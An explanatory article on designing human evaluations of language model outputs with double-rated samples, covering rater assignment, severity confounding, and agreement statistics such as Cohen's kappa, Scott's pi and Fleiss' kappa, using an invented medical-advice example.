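# Human evaluation of model outputs with double-rated samples and agreement statistics

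## What is a double-rated evaluation, and why use one?

In a double-rated evaluation, people called raters judge the output of an AI model, and two raters judge some or all of the same output without seeing each other's verdicts. Researchers use the method mostly for long free text, such as answers to medical questions, summaries of case law or a tutoring program's replies. An item is one thing to be judged, such as an answer to a question, and a rating is one rater's judgement of one item on one criterion. When two raters have judged the same items, a researcher can count how often their ratings match, and so learn how much a model's score depends on who rated its answers.

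Developers use human raters for free text because programs cannot mark it as reliably as a multiple-choice exam. Older automatic measures, such as BLEU for translations and ROUGE for summaries, count the words that an output shares with a reference text. They work poorly on advice, because two sound answers to a patient's question may have few words in common, and a dangerous answer may differ from a safe one by a single "not". Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues (2024), in *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*, reviewed 142 studies and concluded that automatic measures cannot establish whether an answer is clinically accurate and useful. They also distrusted using one language model to grade another. Model judges have still become common, and Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, found them in half of the recent papers they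 read. These judges also need checking, which developers do by comparing their verdicts with those of human experts.

Expert evaluators are scarce. *Thomson* (2026), a report on the continual training of language models, describes clinicians, lawyers and financial analysts as "an expensive, low-throughput resource". This scarcity affects nearly every design choice in these studies, starting with how many people read each answer.

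### One study from start to finish

In *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) asked six physicians to rate answers to patients' questions. The study is small enough to follow from start to finish, and other studies give more detail on the steps it covers only briefly.

The researchers drew 100 questions at random from K-QA, a collection of questions that real patients had typed into an online health service. The questions concern general primary care, so the results can apply only to that field and not to others such as oncology. Physicians had already answered each question. The researchers had two language models, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B, answer them too, in at most 270 words, the length of the longest physician answer. That made 300 items, from which they later dropped four Llama answers that broke off mid-sentence.

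Raters should not know who wrote each answer, because a physician who expects chatbots to do well or badly may score them accordingly. In *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, where two physicians from each specialty graded seven models, the researchers converted every answer to plain text, replaced the models' names with codes and shuffled the order for each case. In *Benchmarking public large language model responses to patient-facing varicose veins questions*, every answer got its own random code, so raters could not use the codes to tell which answers came from the same model. An answer's length can still hint at its source. In the study by Bologna and colleagues, Llama's answers averaged 170 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the physicians' answers averaged 106. Many researchers may not blind raters at all. Of the 142 studies that Tam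 and colleagues reviewed, 41 mentioned blinding the raters, 20 left them unblinded, and most of the rest gave no information.

The next part is the rubric, the written rules for what each criterion means and what earns each mark. Bologna and colleagues chose three criteria: whether the answer is correct, whether it addresses the question, and whether it communicates the risks. Their physicians marked each one on a five-point scale from "disagree" to "agree", with definitions and worked examples in view. They rated both whole answers and single sentences. The researchers merged the five points into three for the analysis because the difference between "agree" and "partially agree" had added little besides variation.

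Raters can interpret the same rubric differently, so careful researchers train them. Bologna and colleagues ran two pilot rounds in which physicians had to give reasons whenever they differed widely from the others. In *SafeTutors* (2026), a study of AI tutoring systems, raters read the guidelines, went through three solved examples for each category of risk (one clearly safe, one clearly unsafe, one borderline), labelled 15 or 30 practice items alone, and then discussed their disagreements as a group. Only those who matched at least 80% of the reference labels went on to the real task.

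The researchers then assign every item to every rater, which is called a fully crossed design, or give each rater only a share of the items, which is called a split workload. Bologna and colleagues halved the work by forming two groups of three physicians and giving each group all the answers to 50 of the questions. Each physician rated 150 answers, and each answer had three raters.

Having three physicians rate each answer is still expensive. A cheaper design is to have one person rate most items and give the rest a double rating, in which two raters judge the same item independently. The double-rated items form the overlap sample. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study by OpenAI and the Kenyan clinic chain Penda Health, used this design on a large scale. In that study, 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 clinic visits, with two raters for 1,387 visits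 (about a quarter) and one for the other 4,279. The items were notes on patients' visits rather than answers from a model, but the design is the same. Double-rated items can also be the majority. In *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, five physicians rated 90 questions that language models had generated, with two physicians on each of 60 questions and one on each of the other 30.

Bologna and colleagues shuffled the questions so that tiredness would not always affect the same ones, but kept the three answers to each question together so that the physicians would not have to keep switching topics. Rating an answer as a whole took them about four minutes on average, and rating it sentence by sentence took nearly eight. The workflow in *Thomson* puts independent rating before any discussion. Two physicians who have already discussed an answer will probably agree about it, so their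 agreement doesn't show how either would have judged it alone.

Researchers calculate agreement before they settle any disputes. The simplest figure is percent agreement, the share of double-rated items on which the two ratings are the same. Most studies add a coefficient such as kappa, which corrects for the matches expected by chance, so that 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Bologna and colleagues, using a variant of kappa, report agreement on whole answers of 0.74 for correctness and 0.71 for relevance, but only 0.24 for whether the answer communicated risks, although the same physicians rated the same answers on all three. Raters can evidently agree well on one criterion and poorly on another, and a single agreement figure for a whole study hides this.

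The last step is to turn ratings into scores, which requires a rule for weighting items with two ratings. In the Penda study, each of the two counted half, so every visit carried equal weight. Bologna and colleagues averaged their ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. When raters judged whole answers, GPT-4 scored 0.92 for correctness, Llama 0.93 and the physicians 0.78. When they judged one sentence at a time, the physicians scored 0.99, GPT-4 0.98 and Llama again 0.93. The researchers suspect that raters of whole answers mistook length for correctness.

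### Two raters can agree and both be wrong

If that suspicion is right, the physicians' correctness ratings agreed fairly well but partly measured something else. Reliability is how far repeated or independent ratings of the same items agree. Validity is how far the ratings measure the quality they are meant to measure. A second rating tests reliability but barely tests validity.

Suppose a model recommends a drug at a dose that the current guideline has cut by half. Two physicians read the answer separately. Both trained when the higher dose was standard and haven't seen the new guideline, so both mark the answer acceptable. They agree perfectly on this item, but the patient would still get twice the proper dose.

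*Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) reports a similar result. Linguists in training marked evaluative language, the wording that expresses a judgement, in texts from several domains. They agreed with one another most on texts about entertainment, but their agreement with a senior researcher on those texts was slight, among the lowest for any domain. The senior researcher may have been the one in error, since the task is so subjective, but the trainees' agreement with one another doesn't show who was right.

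Low agreement is easier to use than high agreement. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) lists the usual causes of low agreement: vague instructions, too little training, or a task on which reasonable people differ. In any of these cases, another rater might have given a different score. High agreement removes that concern, at least for the items and raters compared.

### A running example

The running example is an invented study in which a developer wants to know whether model A or model B gives better medical advice. Both models answer the same 300 clinical questions, which makes 600 answers, and six physicians mark the answers as acceptable or unacceptable. Each physician is the first rater for both models' answers to 50 questions, or 100 answers. For 60 of the questions, a different physician from the first also rates both answers, which adds 120 second ratings. The total is 720 ratings,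 and each physician gives 120 of them, 100 as first rater and 20 as second.

This comes to about 48 hours of expert time at four minutes per answer, the pace of the physicians in *CQA-EVAL*. Those physicians rated three criteria, so a single verdict may take less time. Double rating all 600 answers would take 80 hours, and a fully crossed design, with 3,600 ratings, would take 240.

The 120 double-rated answers came out as follows.

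| | Second rater accepts | Second rater rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater accepts | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| First rater rejects | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 98 | 22 | 120 |

The two physicians gave the same verdict on 102 answers, so percent agreement is 85%, while kappa on the same counts is about 0.48. The other 480 answers each have a single, unchecked rating. The developer would like to use the 85% agreement on the overlap sample to argue that these ratings can be trusted too. Whether they can depends partly on how the developer picked the 60 questions and paired the physicians. It also depends on the bad answers, which are few. Only 30 answers were rejected by at least one physician, and the two physicians disagreed on 18 of those.

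### What researchers do at present

Readers of published studies often cannot check an argument of this kind because the papers leave out the necessary facts. Mei and colleagues read 284 papers in full, dividing them among five people. The papers came from the main computational linguistics conferences of 2024 and 2025, and all included human evaluation of long generated text. The team looked for 20 facts that a reader would need to repeat or interpret the evaluation. More than half of the papers gave seven or fewer.

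Among the papers that stated their numbers, the medians were 3 raters and 170 items, with item counts ranging from 10 to 23,040. Of the papers with more than one rater, 51% reported agreement. Of all papers, 46% gave an agreement figure and only 17% gave the number of items behind it, so in most papers with a figure, a reader cannot tell whether it comes from every item or from a small overlap sample.

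None of the 284 papers used a power analysis, which calculates before a study how many items are needed to detect a difference of a given size. If raters accept 80% of a model's answers in a study of a typical size, such as 170 answers, the margin of error is about six percentage points either way, even if every rating is right. Two models that differ by three or four points would be hard to tell apart. Only about one paper in ten reported a standard error, a standard deviation or a confidence interval.

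About 30% of the papers explained how they handled disagreements between raters. Of these, 38% took a majority vote, 24% averaged the ratings and 17% had the raters reach a consensus. A majority vote can't resolve disagreements in a double-rated study, because two raters who disagree are tied. Mei and colleagues counted leniently, giving papers credit for any mention of a fact, however brief. They accept that an agreement figure may be unnecessary when raters settle every item by discussion, and they don't treat such a figure alone as proof of a good evaluation.

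Health care has its own literature, with more experts in it. Yang, Ko and Woo (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, reviewed 71 studies published up to July 2025, of which all but one tested some version of ChatGPT. "Reliability" in their review mostly means whether people can trust a model's answers, which is a different thing from consistency between raters. Adding up their counts for clinical and public health studies gives this picture of the panels:

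| Who rated | 1–2 raters | 3–5 raters | 6 or more | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians from one specialty | 20 | 17 | 14 | 51 |
| Clinicians from several specialties | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Clinicians together with others | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| No clinicians | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Not clearly stated | – | – | – | 3 |

Nearly three quarters of the studies relied on a single specialty. Raters from one specialty know the subject but may share its habits, which would make the example of the two physicians with the outdated dose realistic. Yang and colleagues also worry that one specialty's view may stand in for decisions that several professions make together in a hospital. They also found clinicians rating how understandable or empathetic an answer would be to patients, though patients are arguably the experts on that.

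The scales ranged from 3 to 12 points. A five-point scale was the most common, used in 24 studies, and 23 used a rubric that the researchers had written for the study. The same term could also mean different things in different studies. "Usefulness", for example, could mean relevance, completeness or clarity. Five studies did not define their criteria.

The limitation most often reported in the studies was the subjectivity of the raters. In clinical studies, the second most common was having too few raters. In public health studies, narrow panels and a lack of standard criteria were also commonly reported. Some studies also reported that raters interpreted the same criterion differently or could not distinguish neighbouring points on the scale. Yang and colleagues recommend defining every score level with example answers and holding practice rounds before rating starts. Of the conference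 papers that Mei and colleagues read, 22% described any procedure of this sort for ensuring the quality of the ratings.

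## How should outputs be divided among the raters?

Written definitions and practice rounds make raters more alike, but raters still differ in severity, which is a general tendency to judge more harshly or more leniently than colleagues. When every rater judges every item, all models face the same mix of strict and lenient raters. If the items are split among raters, one model can get more lenient raters than another, and the difference in severity then looks like a difference in quality.

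### How an assignment can create a false result

Suppose the developer in the running example sends all 300 of model A's answers to physicians 1, 2 and 3, and all 300 of model B's to physicians 4, 5 and 6. The models are equally good, but physicians 1 to 3 are lenient and accept 90% of the answers they read, while physicians 4 to 6 accept 75%. Model A ends up with 270 acceptable answers and model B with 225, a gap of 15 percentage points. In a standard significance test, the gap would be nearly five standard errors, far more than chance could explain. The developer would wrongly conclude that model A is better, and adding questions would only increase their confidence. This problem is called confounding. Because different physicians rated each model, nobody can tell from the data whether the models or the physicians caused the gap.

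The remedy is to give both models' answers to a question to the same physician.

| | Physicians 1–3 accept | Physicians 4–6 accept | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate panels, model A | 90% | – | 90% |
| Separate panels, model B | – | 75% | 75% |
| Same physician for both answers, model A | 90% | 75% | 82.5% |
| Same physician for both answers, model B | 90% | 75% | 82.5% |

The gap disappears because severity now affects both models equally. The score of 82.5% still depends on the panel, since six lenient physicians would have given both models 90%. So this remedy removes the effect of severity from the comparison between models, but not from the estimate of how many of a model's answers are acceptable.

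The developer could also assign the 600 answers at random without keeping the two answers to a question together. Neither model would have a built-in advantage, but one could still get more of the lenient physicians by chance. In *Pearmut*, a description of their software for running translation evaluations, Zouhar and Kocmi (2026) warn that under random assignment a pessimistic annotator may see one model more often than another. With the severities above, this would typically shift the comparison by about half a point in a study of 600 answers, and by more than two points in a study with 20 answers per model.

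The 15-point gap is invented, but real groups of raters can differ by more. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), well-qualified annotators marked translation errors using the same protocol as annotators in a large public campaign. They found 3.34 errors per segment (a sentence or short passage) and spent about two and a half minutes on each, while the campaign's annotators found 0.65 and spent 34 seconds. Effort and skill probably explain more of this difference than severity does, but any of the three would produce a false result if each group had rated a different system.

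### Four designs

The table shows four ways of dividing the 300 questions among the six physicians, P1 to P6. In all four, whoever rates a question rates both models' answers to it. The hours are based on four minutes per answer.

| Questions | Fully crossed | Split, no overlap | Split with an overlap sample | Rotating groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | all six | P1 | P1, plus a colleague on 10 | P1, P2, P3 |
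| 51–100 | all six | P2 | P2, plus a colleague on 10 | P2, P3, P4 |
| 101–150 | all six | P3 | P3, plus a colleague on 10 | P3, P4, P5 |
| 151–200 | all six | P4 | P4, plus a colleague on 10 | P4, P5, P6 |
| 201–250 | all six | P5 | P5, plus a colleague on 10 | P5, P6, P1 |
| 251–300 | all six | P6 | P6, plus a colleague on 10 | P6, P1, P2 |
| Ratings | 3,600 | 600 | 720 | 1,800 |
| Hours | 240 | 40 | 48 | 120 |

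The fully crossed design gives the analyst the most information. All six physicians read the same answers, so any difference between their acceptance rates comes from the physicians. The analyst can calculate agreement for each of the 15 pairs of physicians, and each answer gets six verdicts. Because of the cost, researchers mostly use this design on small sets. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten lay people each rated all 90 answers that three models gave to 30 patients' posts from an online forum.

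A split with no overlap needs the fewest ratings, and it can still compare the models fairly. It gives no measure of agreement, because no two people read the same answer. It also makes each rater's severity hard to measure. If P1 accepts 90% and P4 accepts 75%, P4 may be stricter or may have drawn the harder questions. Assigning the questions at random makes the second explanation less likely, but with 100 answers each, two equally strict physicians could easily differ by as much as ten points. Only one person judges each answer, so the analyst cannot separate the answer's quality from that person's rating habits.

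An overlap sample takes eight more hours of work and provides a measure of agreement. It also lets the analyst compare two physicians on identical answers, so question difficulty doesn't affect the comparison. Both benefits apply only to the physicians who rate the overlap sample. If P1 and P2 supply all the double ratings, the agreement figure describes only those two, not the other four.

With rotating groups, every answer has three verdicts and every physician shares questions with several others. P1 and P4 share no questions in the table, but both share questions with P2. The analyst can therefore estimate how strict each is compared with P2, and so compare them with each other. Two fixed groups of three, each rating half the questions, would take the same 120 hours, but no physician would share questions with anyone in the other group. If one group then accepted fewer answers, the analyst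 would again be unable to tell whether its physicians were stricter or its questions were harder.

Both kinds of split are harder to organise when the questions are specialised. *AI Consilium* (2026), a study of models that simulate a panel of medical specialists, gave each of its six physicians only cases from their own clinical field. This makes the ratings better informed but harder to interpret. If the only cardiologist on a panel rejects many answers, the cardiologist may be strict or the models may be bad at cardiology, and it would take a second cardiologist to find out which.

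### Pairing the physicians in the running example

The overlap sample in the running example has 60 questions, and six physicians can form 15 different pairs, so each pair can share four questions. The developer shuffles the 300 questions and assigns 50 to each physician as first rater. From each physician's 50, the developer picks ten at random and sends two to each of the other five physicians for a second rating. The table shows how many questions each combination gets.

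| First rater | P1 second | P2 second | P3 second | P4 second | P5 second | P6 second | No second rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | – | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| P2 | 2 | – | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| P3 | 2 | 2 | – | 2 | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| P4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | – | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| P5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | – | 2 | 40 |
| P6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | – | 40 |

Every physician is first rater on ten of the shared questions and second rater on another ten, so nobody acts mainly as a checker. Each pair of physicians shares only eight answers (two models' answers to four questions), too few to estimate how well those two agree. The developer can measure overall agreement by pooling all 120 double-rated answers, and can compare each physician with the other five as a group on 40 answers.

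Suppose P4 accepts 28 of those 40 answers and the colleagues accept 34 of them, a gap of 15 percentage points. If the gap comes from eight disagreements, with P4 stricter in seven, equally strict physicians would produce a split at least that lopsided about 7% of the time. An overlap of this size can suggest that a physician is very strict, but it is too small to measure slight differences in severity.

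For the same 120 extra ratings, the developer could instead have all six physicians rate a common core of 12 questions (24 answers). This would make it easier to compare how severely they rate. However, the agreement figure would be based on 12 questions instead of 60, so a few odd questions could distort it.

### Testing assignment rules on 140,000 ratings

These arguments are mostly arithmetic and don't show how much assignment matters with real raters. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) measured this for machine translation. Professional translators rated the output of 15 English-to-German and 13 English-to-Chinese systems from a 2022 evaluation campaign. Both sets used the same 181 source documents, but the German set included only the first ten segments of each. For each document, the same three translators rated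 every system's output, giving nearly 140,000 segment ratings in total.

The translators highlighted each error, assigned it a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and rated the error's severity as minor or major. A formula turned the errors into a score, and the researchers ranked the systems by average score. Translators who worked on identical texts still produced different distributions of scores. After looking through the data, Riley and colleagues put this down mainly to differences in leniency, since some translators marked errors as minor that others marked as major.

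The two language pairs also differed in design. For German, seven translators rotated through seven sets of documents in groups of three, so each rated three sets and shared documents with four of the others. For Chinese, two separate groups of three translators each rated half the documents.

Because every item had three ratings, the researchers could simulate studies that collected only one rating per item. They chose a set of documents and an assignment rule, used the rule to pick one of the three translators for each item, and ranked the systems from those ratings alone. They repeated this with new random draws, simulating 250 studies for most settings. They compared only studies that used the same documents, so any change in the ranking came from which translator rated which item.

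Their measure is the stable ranking probability. The researchers compare every ordered pair of simulated studies and count a success if every statistically significant difference between systems in the first study has the same direction in the second, whether or not it is significant there. The measure is the share of ordered pairs that succeed.

Suppose one study finds that system X is significantly better than Y, and Y significantly better than Z. A repeat ranks them X, Z, Y, and finds only X significantly better than Y. Checked against the original, the repeat fails because it reverses Y and Z, and it gets no partial credit for agreeing on X and Y. Checked against the repeat, the original passes because it confirms the repeat's only significant difference. These two studies alone would give a probability of 0.5. Riley and colleagues chose such a strict measure because many of their systems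 were so far apart in quality that almost any study would rank them correctly, and those easy cases dominated the usual correlation measures.

Stability is a form of reliability and doesn't establish validity. Riley and colleagues accept that a more stable method could move the ranking away from the true one.

Grouping made the largest difference. The researchers compared three rules:

- No grouping, so a translator might get more output from some systems than from others.
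- Balanced numbers, so each translator got equally many outputs from every system, though possibly from different documents.
- Full grouping, so one translator rated every system's version of a given document.

Full grouping did best and, for German, roughly doubled stability compared with no grouping. Balanced numbers also helped a lot, but generally less than full grouping. Balancing stops a lenient translator from favouring one system overall. Full grouping also accounts for a translator's opinions about particular texts, such as strict views on style in one domain. A physician can likewise be lenient in general but very strict about antibiotics, so a physician who rates one model's answer about antibiotics should also rate the other's.

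### Equal shares of the work

The evidence on how evenly to divide the work is less clear. Riley and colleagues compared studies in which all translators rated the same amount with studies in which a few did most of the rating. Rankings were more stable with equal shares for German, but with very unequal shares for Chinese.

They attribute the conflict to how the translators agreed. The table uses Kendall's tau, which measures how similar two rankings are. It is 1 when the rankings are identical, around 0 when unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

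| Average agreement between two translators on the order of the systems | English–German | English–Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Within a single document | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Over all the documents they shared | 0.69 | 0.85 |

The Chinese translators disagreed more than the German translators about single documents but, over many documents, ranked the systems nearly the same way. When one Chinese translator rated almost everything in a set, the disagreements averaged out, and the choice of translator hardly mattered. When three shared the set, each rated fewer documents, so less of the noise averaged out. The German translators disagreed more persistently about which systems were better, so the results of a study that used only a few of them depended more on which ones it used.

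Riley and colleagues recommend equal shares, together with clear guidelines and training to reduce disagreement on single documents. This recommendation rests on an interpretation of two datasets that support opposite conclusions and also differ in their systems, document lengths and grouping of translators. Another reason to prefer equal shares is that if one physician in the running example rated most of the answers, repeating the study with that physician might give a very stable ranking that mostly reflected one person's judgment. This can happen by accident, because many rating platforms don't limit how many items a fast worker takes.

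By their figures, spending a fixed budget on one rating per document was also more effective than spending it on two ratings each for half as many documents.

### Can rescaling correct for strict raters?

Researchers can try to remove differences in severity between raters after collecting the ratings. A common method is to convert each score to a z-score by subtracting the rater's average score and dividing by the standard deviation of that rater's scores, which measures how widely they spread. Each rater's scores then have an average of 0 and the same spread.

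Riley and colleagues found that z-scores helped most in badly designed studies, clearly improving stability when there was no grouping or when a few translators did most of the rating. Z-scores could make up for the lack of grouping in the Chinese data, but they did not make up for unequal shares in the German data. In studies with full grouping and equal shares, the gains were often small, and Riley and colleagues recommend z-scores only weakly.

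The small gains make sense because, if a physician rates equally many answers from both models, subtracting that physician's average lowers both models' scores by the same amount and leaves the gap unchanged. Only dividing by the standard deviation can change the gap, by giving some raters more weight than others. If verdicts are yes or no, a physician who accepts 90% of answers has a standard deviation of 0.30, and one who accepts 75% has 0.43, so each verdict from the more lenient physician would count about 1.4 times as much. There is no obvious reason to weight verdicts this way, and the result is no longer a percentage of acceptable answers.

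Rescaling can't fix complete confounding. If P1 to P3 rate only model A and P4 to P6 rate only model B, subtracting each physician's average makes both models' average scores zero. This would remove the false 15-point gap, but also any real gap between the models.

Another approach is to estimate severity and quality together, with a model from educational testing named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies it to ratings of summaries, with extra terms for the criterion and for the steps of the rating scale. For yes-or-no verdicts on a single criterion it reduces to

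log(p / (1 − p)) = quality of the answer − severity of the rater,

where p is the probability that the rater accepts the answer. An answer with a quality of 1.65 has a 90% chance of acceptance from a physician with a severity of −0.55 and a 75% chance from one with a severity of +0.55. The difference between lenient and strict is therefore larger for borderline answers than for excellent ones, which a simple subtraction ignores.

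The model needs ratings that connect the raters, such as those from a rotating design or an overlap sample. Without them, the analyst must assume that the raters' batches were equally good. The model also gives each rater a single severity, so it would poorly describe the physician who is strict only about antibiotics. *Rating the Raters* (2026), which applies Rasch's approach to ratings of hate speech, treats this kind of poor fit as information about the raters, the items or the concept being rated, rather than a reason to adjust the model.

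### What translation campaigns do now

Riley and colleagues studied translations from 2022, supplied by the annual campaign of the machine translation conference WMT. The campaign has since moved towards the same principles. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 round, which evaluated 60 systems. For most language pairs, the organisers divided the work into tasks of about an hour, each done by one annotator and containing output from several systems. Every segment got two ratings, except in two language pairs that used a different protocol, where each segment got one.

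The organisers also gave all annotators for a language the same "control task", so they could model each annotator's bias and reliability. This small set was fully crossed, while the rest of the workload was split. Correlations between annotators' scores on the shared set ranged from 0.17 (English to Maasai) to 0.96 (English to Egyptian Arabic). Two language pairs had only one annotator, so the organisers could not report agreement for them.

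In 2025, annotators still scored one translation at a time. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley et al., 2025) tested showing two translations side by side, and *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz et al., 2026) extended this to as many as four. In the second study's main experiment, professional translators scored ten Japanese translations of the same English documents, one of them by a human, from 0 to 100. Showing three translations at once instead of one reduced the time per segment from 78 to 54 seconds and the average difference between two annotators from 20 to 17 points. Rankings based on part of the data became only slightly more stable, and annotators who scored the same translation twice were no more consistent with themselves. Adding a fourth translation brought no further gain.

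WMT (2026) planned contrastive evaluation of this kind for its 2026 campaign, using the tool by Zouhar and Kocmi, with people judging nearly every submitted system. To afford this, the organisers intended to sample weaker systems less and less as ratings came in. This spends more of the budget on comparing the top systems that are close in quality, but it makes the weaker systems' scores less precise and leaves fewer documents on which all systems can be compared.

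### Keeping the ratings independent

The second rater should not see the first rater's scores, comments or notes, since knowing them would undo much of the benefit of careful assignment. The researchers should also mix the double-rated items in with the rest so that raters can't tell which they are. A physician who knows that a colleague will check certain answers may take more care over them, and the agreement figure would then overstate the reliability of the single ratings.

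Researchers sometimes give up independence on purpose. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), translators revised error markings that they, a colleague or a program had already made. A second look can catch errors that the first pass missed. But a rater who starts from a colleague's markings will tend to keep many of them, which inflates agreement just as discussion beforehand does.

Each rater also needs a separate random order. If two physicians read the answers in the same order, both may be tired by the last 20, or both may judge a mediocre answer kindly because it follows a terrible one. Their ratings would then agree for reasons unrelated to the quality of the answer being rated.

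Removing the models' names still leaves clues to their identity. In *AI Consilium*, the researchers also hid the conditions under which the models had worked, and did not show physicians the matching output from the other condition, so that they could not compare the two. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), clinicians compared answers from two of four systems. The software chose the two systems at random and randomly placed their answers on the left or right of the screen. Each system's citation style could reveal its identity, so the researchers based their main analysis on raters who saw the answers without citations. They also hid the systems' identities from the people analysing the data.

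Side-by-side display creates a different kind of dependence, because an answer may look worse next to an excellent one. Zouhar and colleagues found that a translation scored consistently but very slightly lower when a stronger one was on the same screen, and that position on the screen hardly mattered. They had shuffled the translations, which spreads any such effect over all the systems. Shuffling would not help in a study of just two models, since each answer always has the same neighbour. The developer in the running example can have the same physician rate both answers to a question without showing them together, as the translators did in the data of Riley and colleagues.

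### A large medical study that documents its assignment

Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, combined several of these designs. Ten physicians marked five language models' answers to 3,800 medical questions in German as correct or incorrect, or declined to judge them. All ten rated a core of 200 questions. The researchers distributed the other 3,600 in rotation among nine of the physicians, with two for each question, so that each of the nine had 1,000 questions in all. They randomised the assignment and the order, and the physicians worked without discussion. Each physician judged all five answers to every question they received, so that a rater's severity would apply equally to all the models.

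This design took 9,200 readings of a question with its five answers, not counting those needed to settle disagreements. A fully crossed design would have taken 38,000. The researchers can compare every physician with every other on the 1,000 answers in the core, and the remaining questions broaden the sample.

Outside the core, the tenth physician rated only questions on which the first two had failed to agree about at least one answer. Those questions are probably harder than average, so a low acceptance rate on them would be weak evidence that the tenth physician was severe. The tenth physician can be compared fairly with the others only on the core.

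The ten physicians also saw reference answers, taken from the students' flashcards that had supplied the questions. Both raters of a question saw the same answer, so an error in a flashcard could mislead them both.

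## How are kappa and related statistics calculated?

In the running example, the physicians matched on 102 of the 120 double-rated answers, a percent agreement of 85%. That figure is hard to interpret alone because they found most of the answers acceptable. Two physicians who each accepted 83% of the answers at random, without reading them, would still match on about 72%. A University of York teaching text, *Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa*, describes two observers whose ratings are unrelated but who agree on 68% of cases, not far below the 80% of another pair.

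Percent agreement also depends on the number of categories. Two raters choosing at random agree half the time with two equally likely categories and a third of the time with three. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio's survey of these statistics, concludes that for both reasons percent agreement cannot be compared across studies. A rubric with two levels tends to look more reliable than one with five, even if the raters are equally careful.

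### Cohen's kappa

In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a coefficient that corrects for chance:

kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Kappa is (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe), where Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the share of matches expected if the two raters' ratings were unrelated. The numerator is the agreement achieved above that expected level, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement above it.

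For the running example, the calculation goes as follows.

1. The first raters accepted 100 of the 120 answers (0.833) and the second raters accepted 98 (0.817). If their verdicts were unrelated, both would accept 0.833 × 0.817 = 0.681 of the answers.
2. The first raters rejected 0.167 and the second raters 0.183, so both would reject 0.167 × 0.183 = 0.031.
3. Expected agreement is the sum, 0.711.
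4. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.711) / (1 − 0.711) = 0.139 / 0.289 = 0.48.

Another way to picture expected agreement is to shuffle the second raters' 120 verdicts and hand them out again at random. On average, about 85 of them (71%) would match the first raters' verdicts. The physicians matched on 102, nearly 17 more, which is 48% of the roughly 35 additional matches needed for perfect agreement. The shuffled verdicts are only a baseline, and they don't imply that the physicians guessed on 71% of the answers, or that they guessed at all.

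A kappa of 0.48 does not mean that 48% of the ratings are correct. Suppose that 89% of the answers are truly acceptable, that each physician judges 92% of both good and bad answers correctly, and that their mistakes are unrelated. They would agree on about 85% of the answers, and kappa would be about 0.48. The same counts could also come from physicians who are wrong about the same answers far more often, and kappa cannot distinguish the two cases.

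Researchers often describe a kappa value with a verbal label. *Beyond kappa* (Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues, 1999) gives the usual bands, in which values from 0.40 to 0.75 count as fair to good. It also reports that Landis and Koch, who proposed an influential early set of bands, acknowledged that theirs were "clearly arbitrary".

### When the pairs keep changing

Cohen assumed that the same two people rate every item. To calculate expected agreement, his formula multiplies one person's acceptance rate by the other's. When the workload is split, the pairs change from item to item. The "first rater" in the running example is six different physicians, each of whom is sometimes also the "second rater". The acceptance rates of 0.833 and 0.817 are therefore pooled across physicians and don't describe any one person.

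Kappa can depend on which physician's rating is listed first. Suppose the spreadsheet listed the more lenient physician first for each of the 18 disputed answers. The four counts would change from 90, 10, 8 and 12 to 90, 18, 0 and 12. The physicians' verdicts and the 85% agreement would stay the same, but expected agreement would fall to 0.70 and kappa would rise slightly to 0.50.

The developer could avoid the problem by calculating a separate kappa for each of the 15 pairs of physicians and averaging them, but each pair shares only eight answers. In roughly one in ten pairs, both physicians would accept all eight. Expected agreement would then be 1, and kappa would be undefined because its formula would divide zero by zero.

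Scott's pi, which is older than kappa, works better here. It uses the same formula but estimates expected agreement from all the ratings pooled together (Scott, 1955). Of the physicians' 240 ratings on the overlap sample, 198 were acceptances, a share of 0.825. Expected agreement is 0.825² + 0.175² = 0.711, and pi is 0.48. Swapping the columns doesn't change pi, because the pool stays the same.

Artstein and Poesio say the choice between kappa and pi depends on what a researcher means by "chance." Kappa uses the chance agreement between the particular people who produced the data, while pi uses the chance agreement between any two raters. They reject a common claim that pi works only if the raters have similar habits. The developer wants to know how much a rating depends on which physician gave it, so pi's meaning of chance fits better.

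Fleiss' kappa extends the same idea to more than two ratings per item. Banerjee and colleagues describe the study that motivated it, in which 30 patients each saw six psychiatrists drawn at random from a pool of 43, and each psychiatrist placed the patient in one of five categories. Joseph Fleiss measured agreement on each patient as the share of pairs of psychiatrists who chose the same category, then averaged this share over the patients. If two of three physicians accept an answer and the third rejects it, one of the three pairs agrees, so agreement on that answer is one third. Expected agreement is again calculated from the pooled ratings. With two ratings per item, Fleiss' kappa equals Scott's pi, so it is also 0.48 for the running example.

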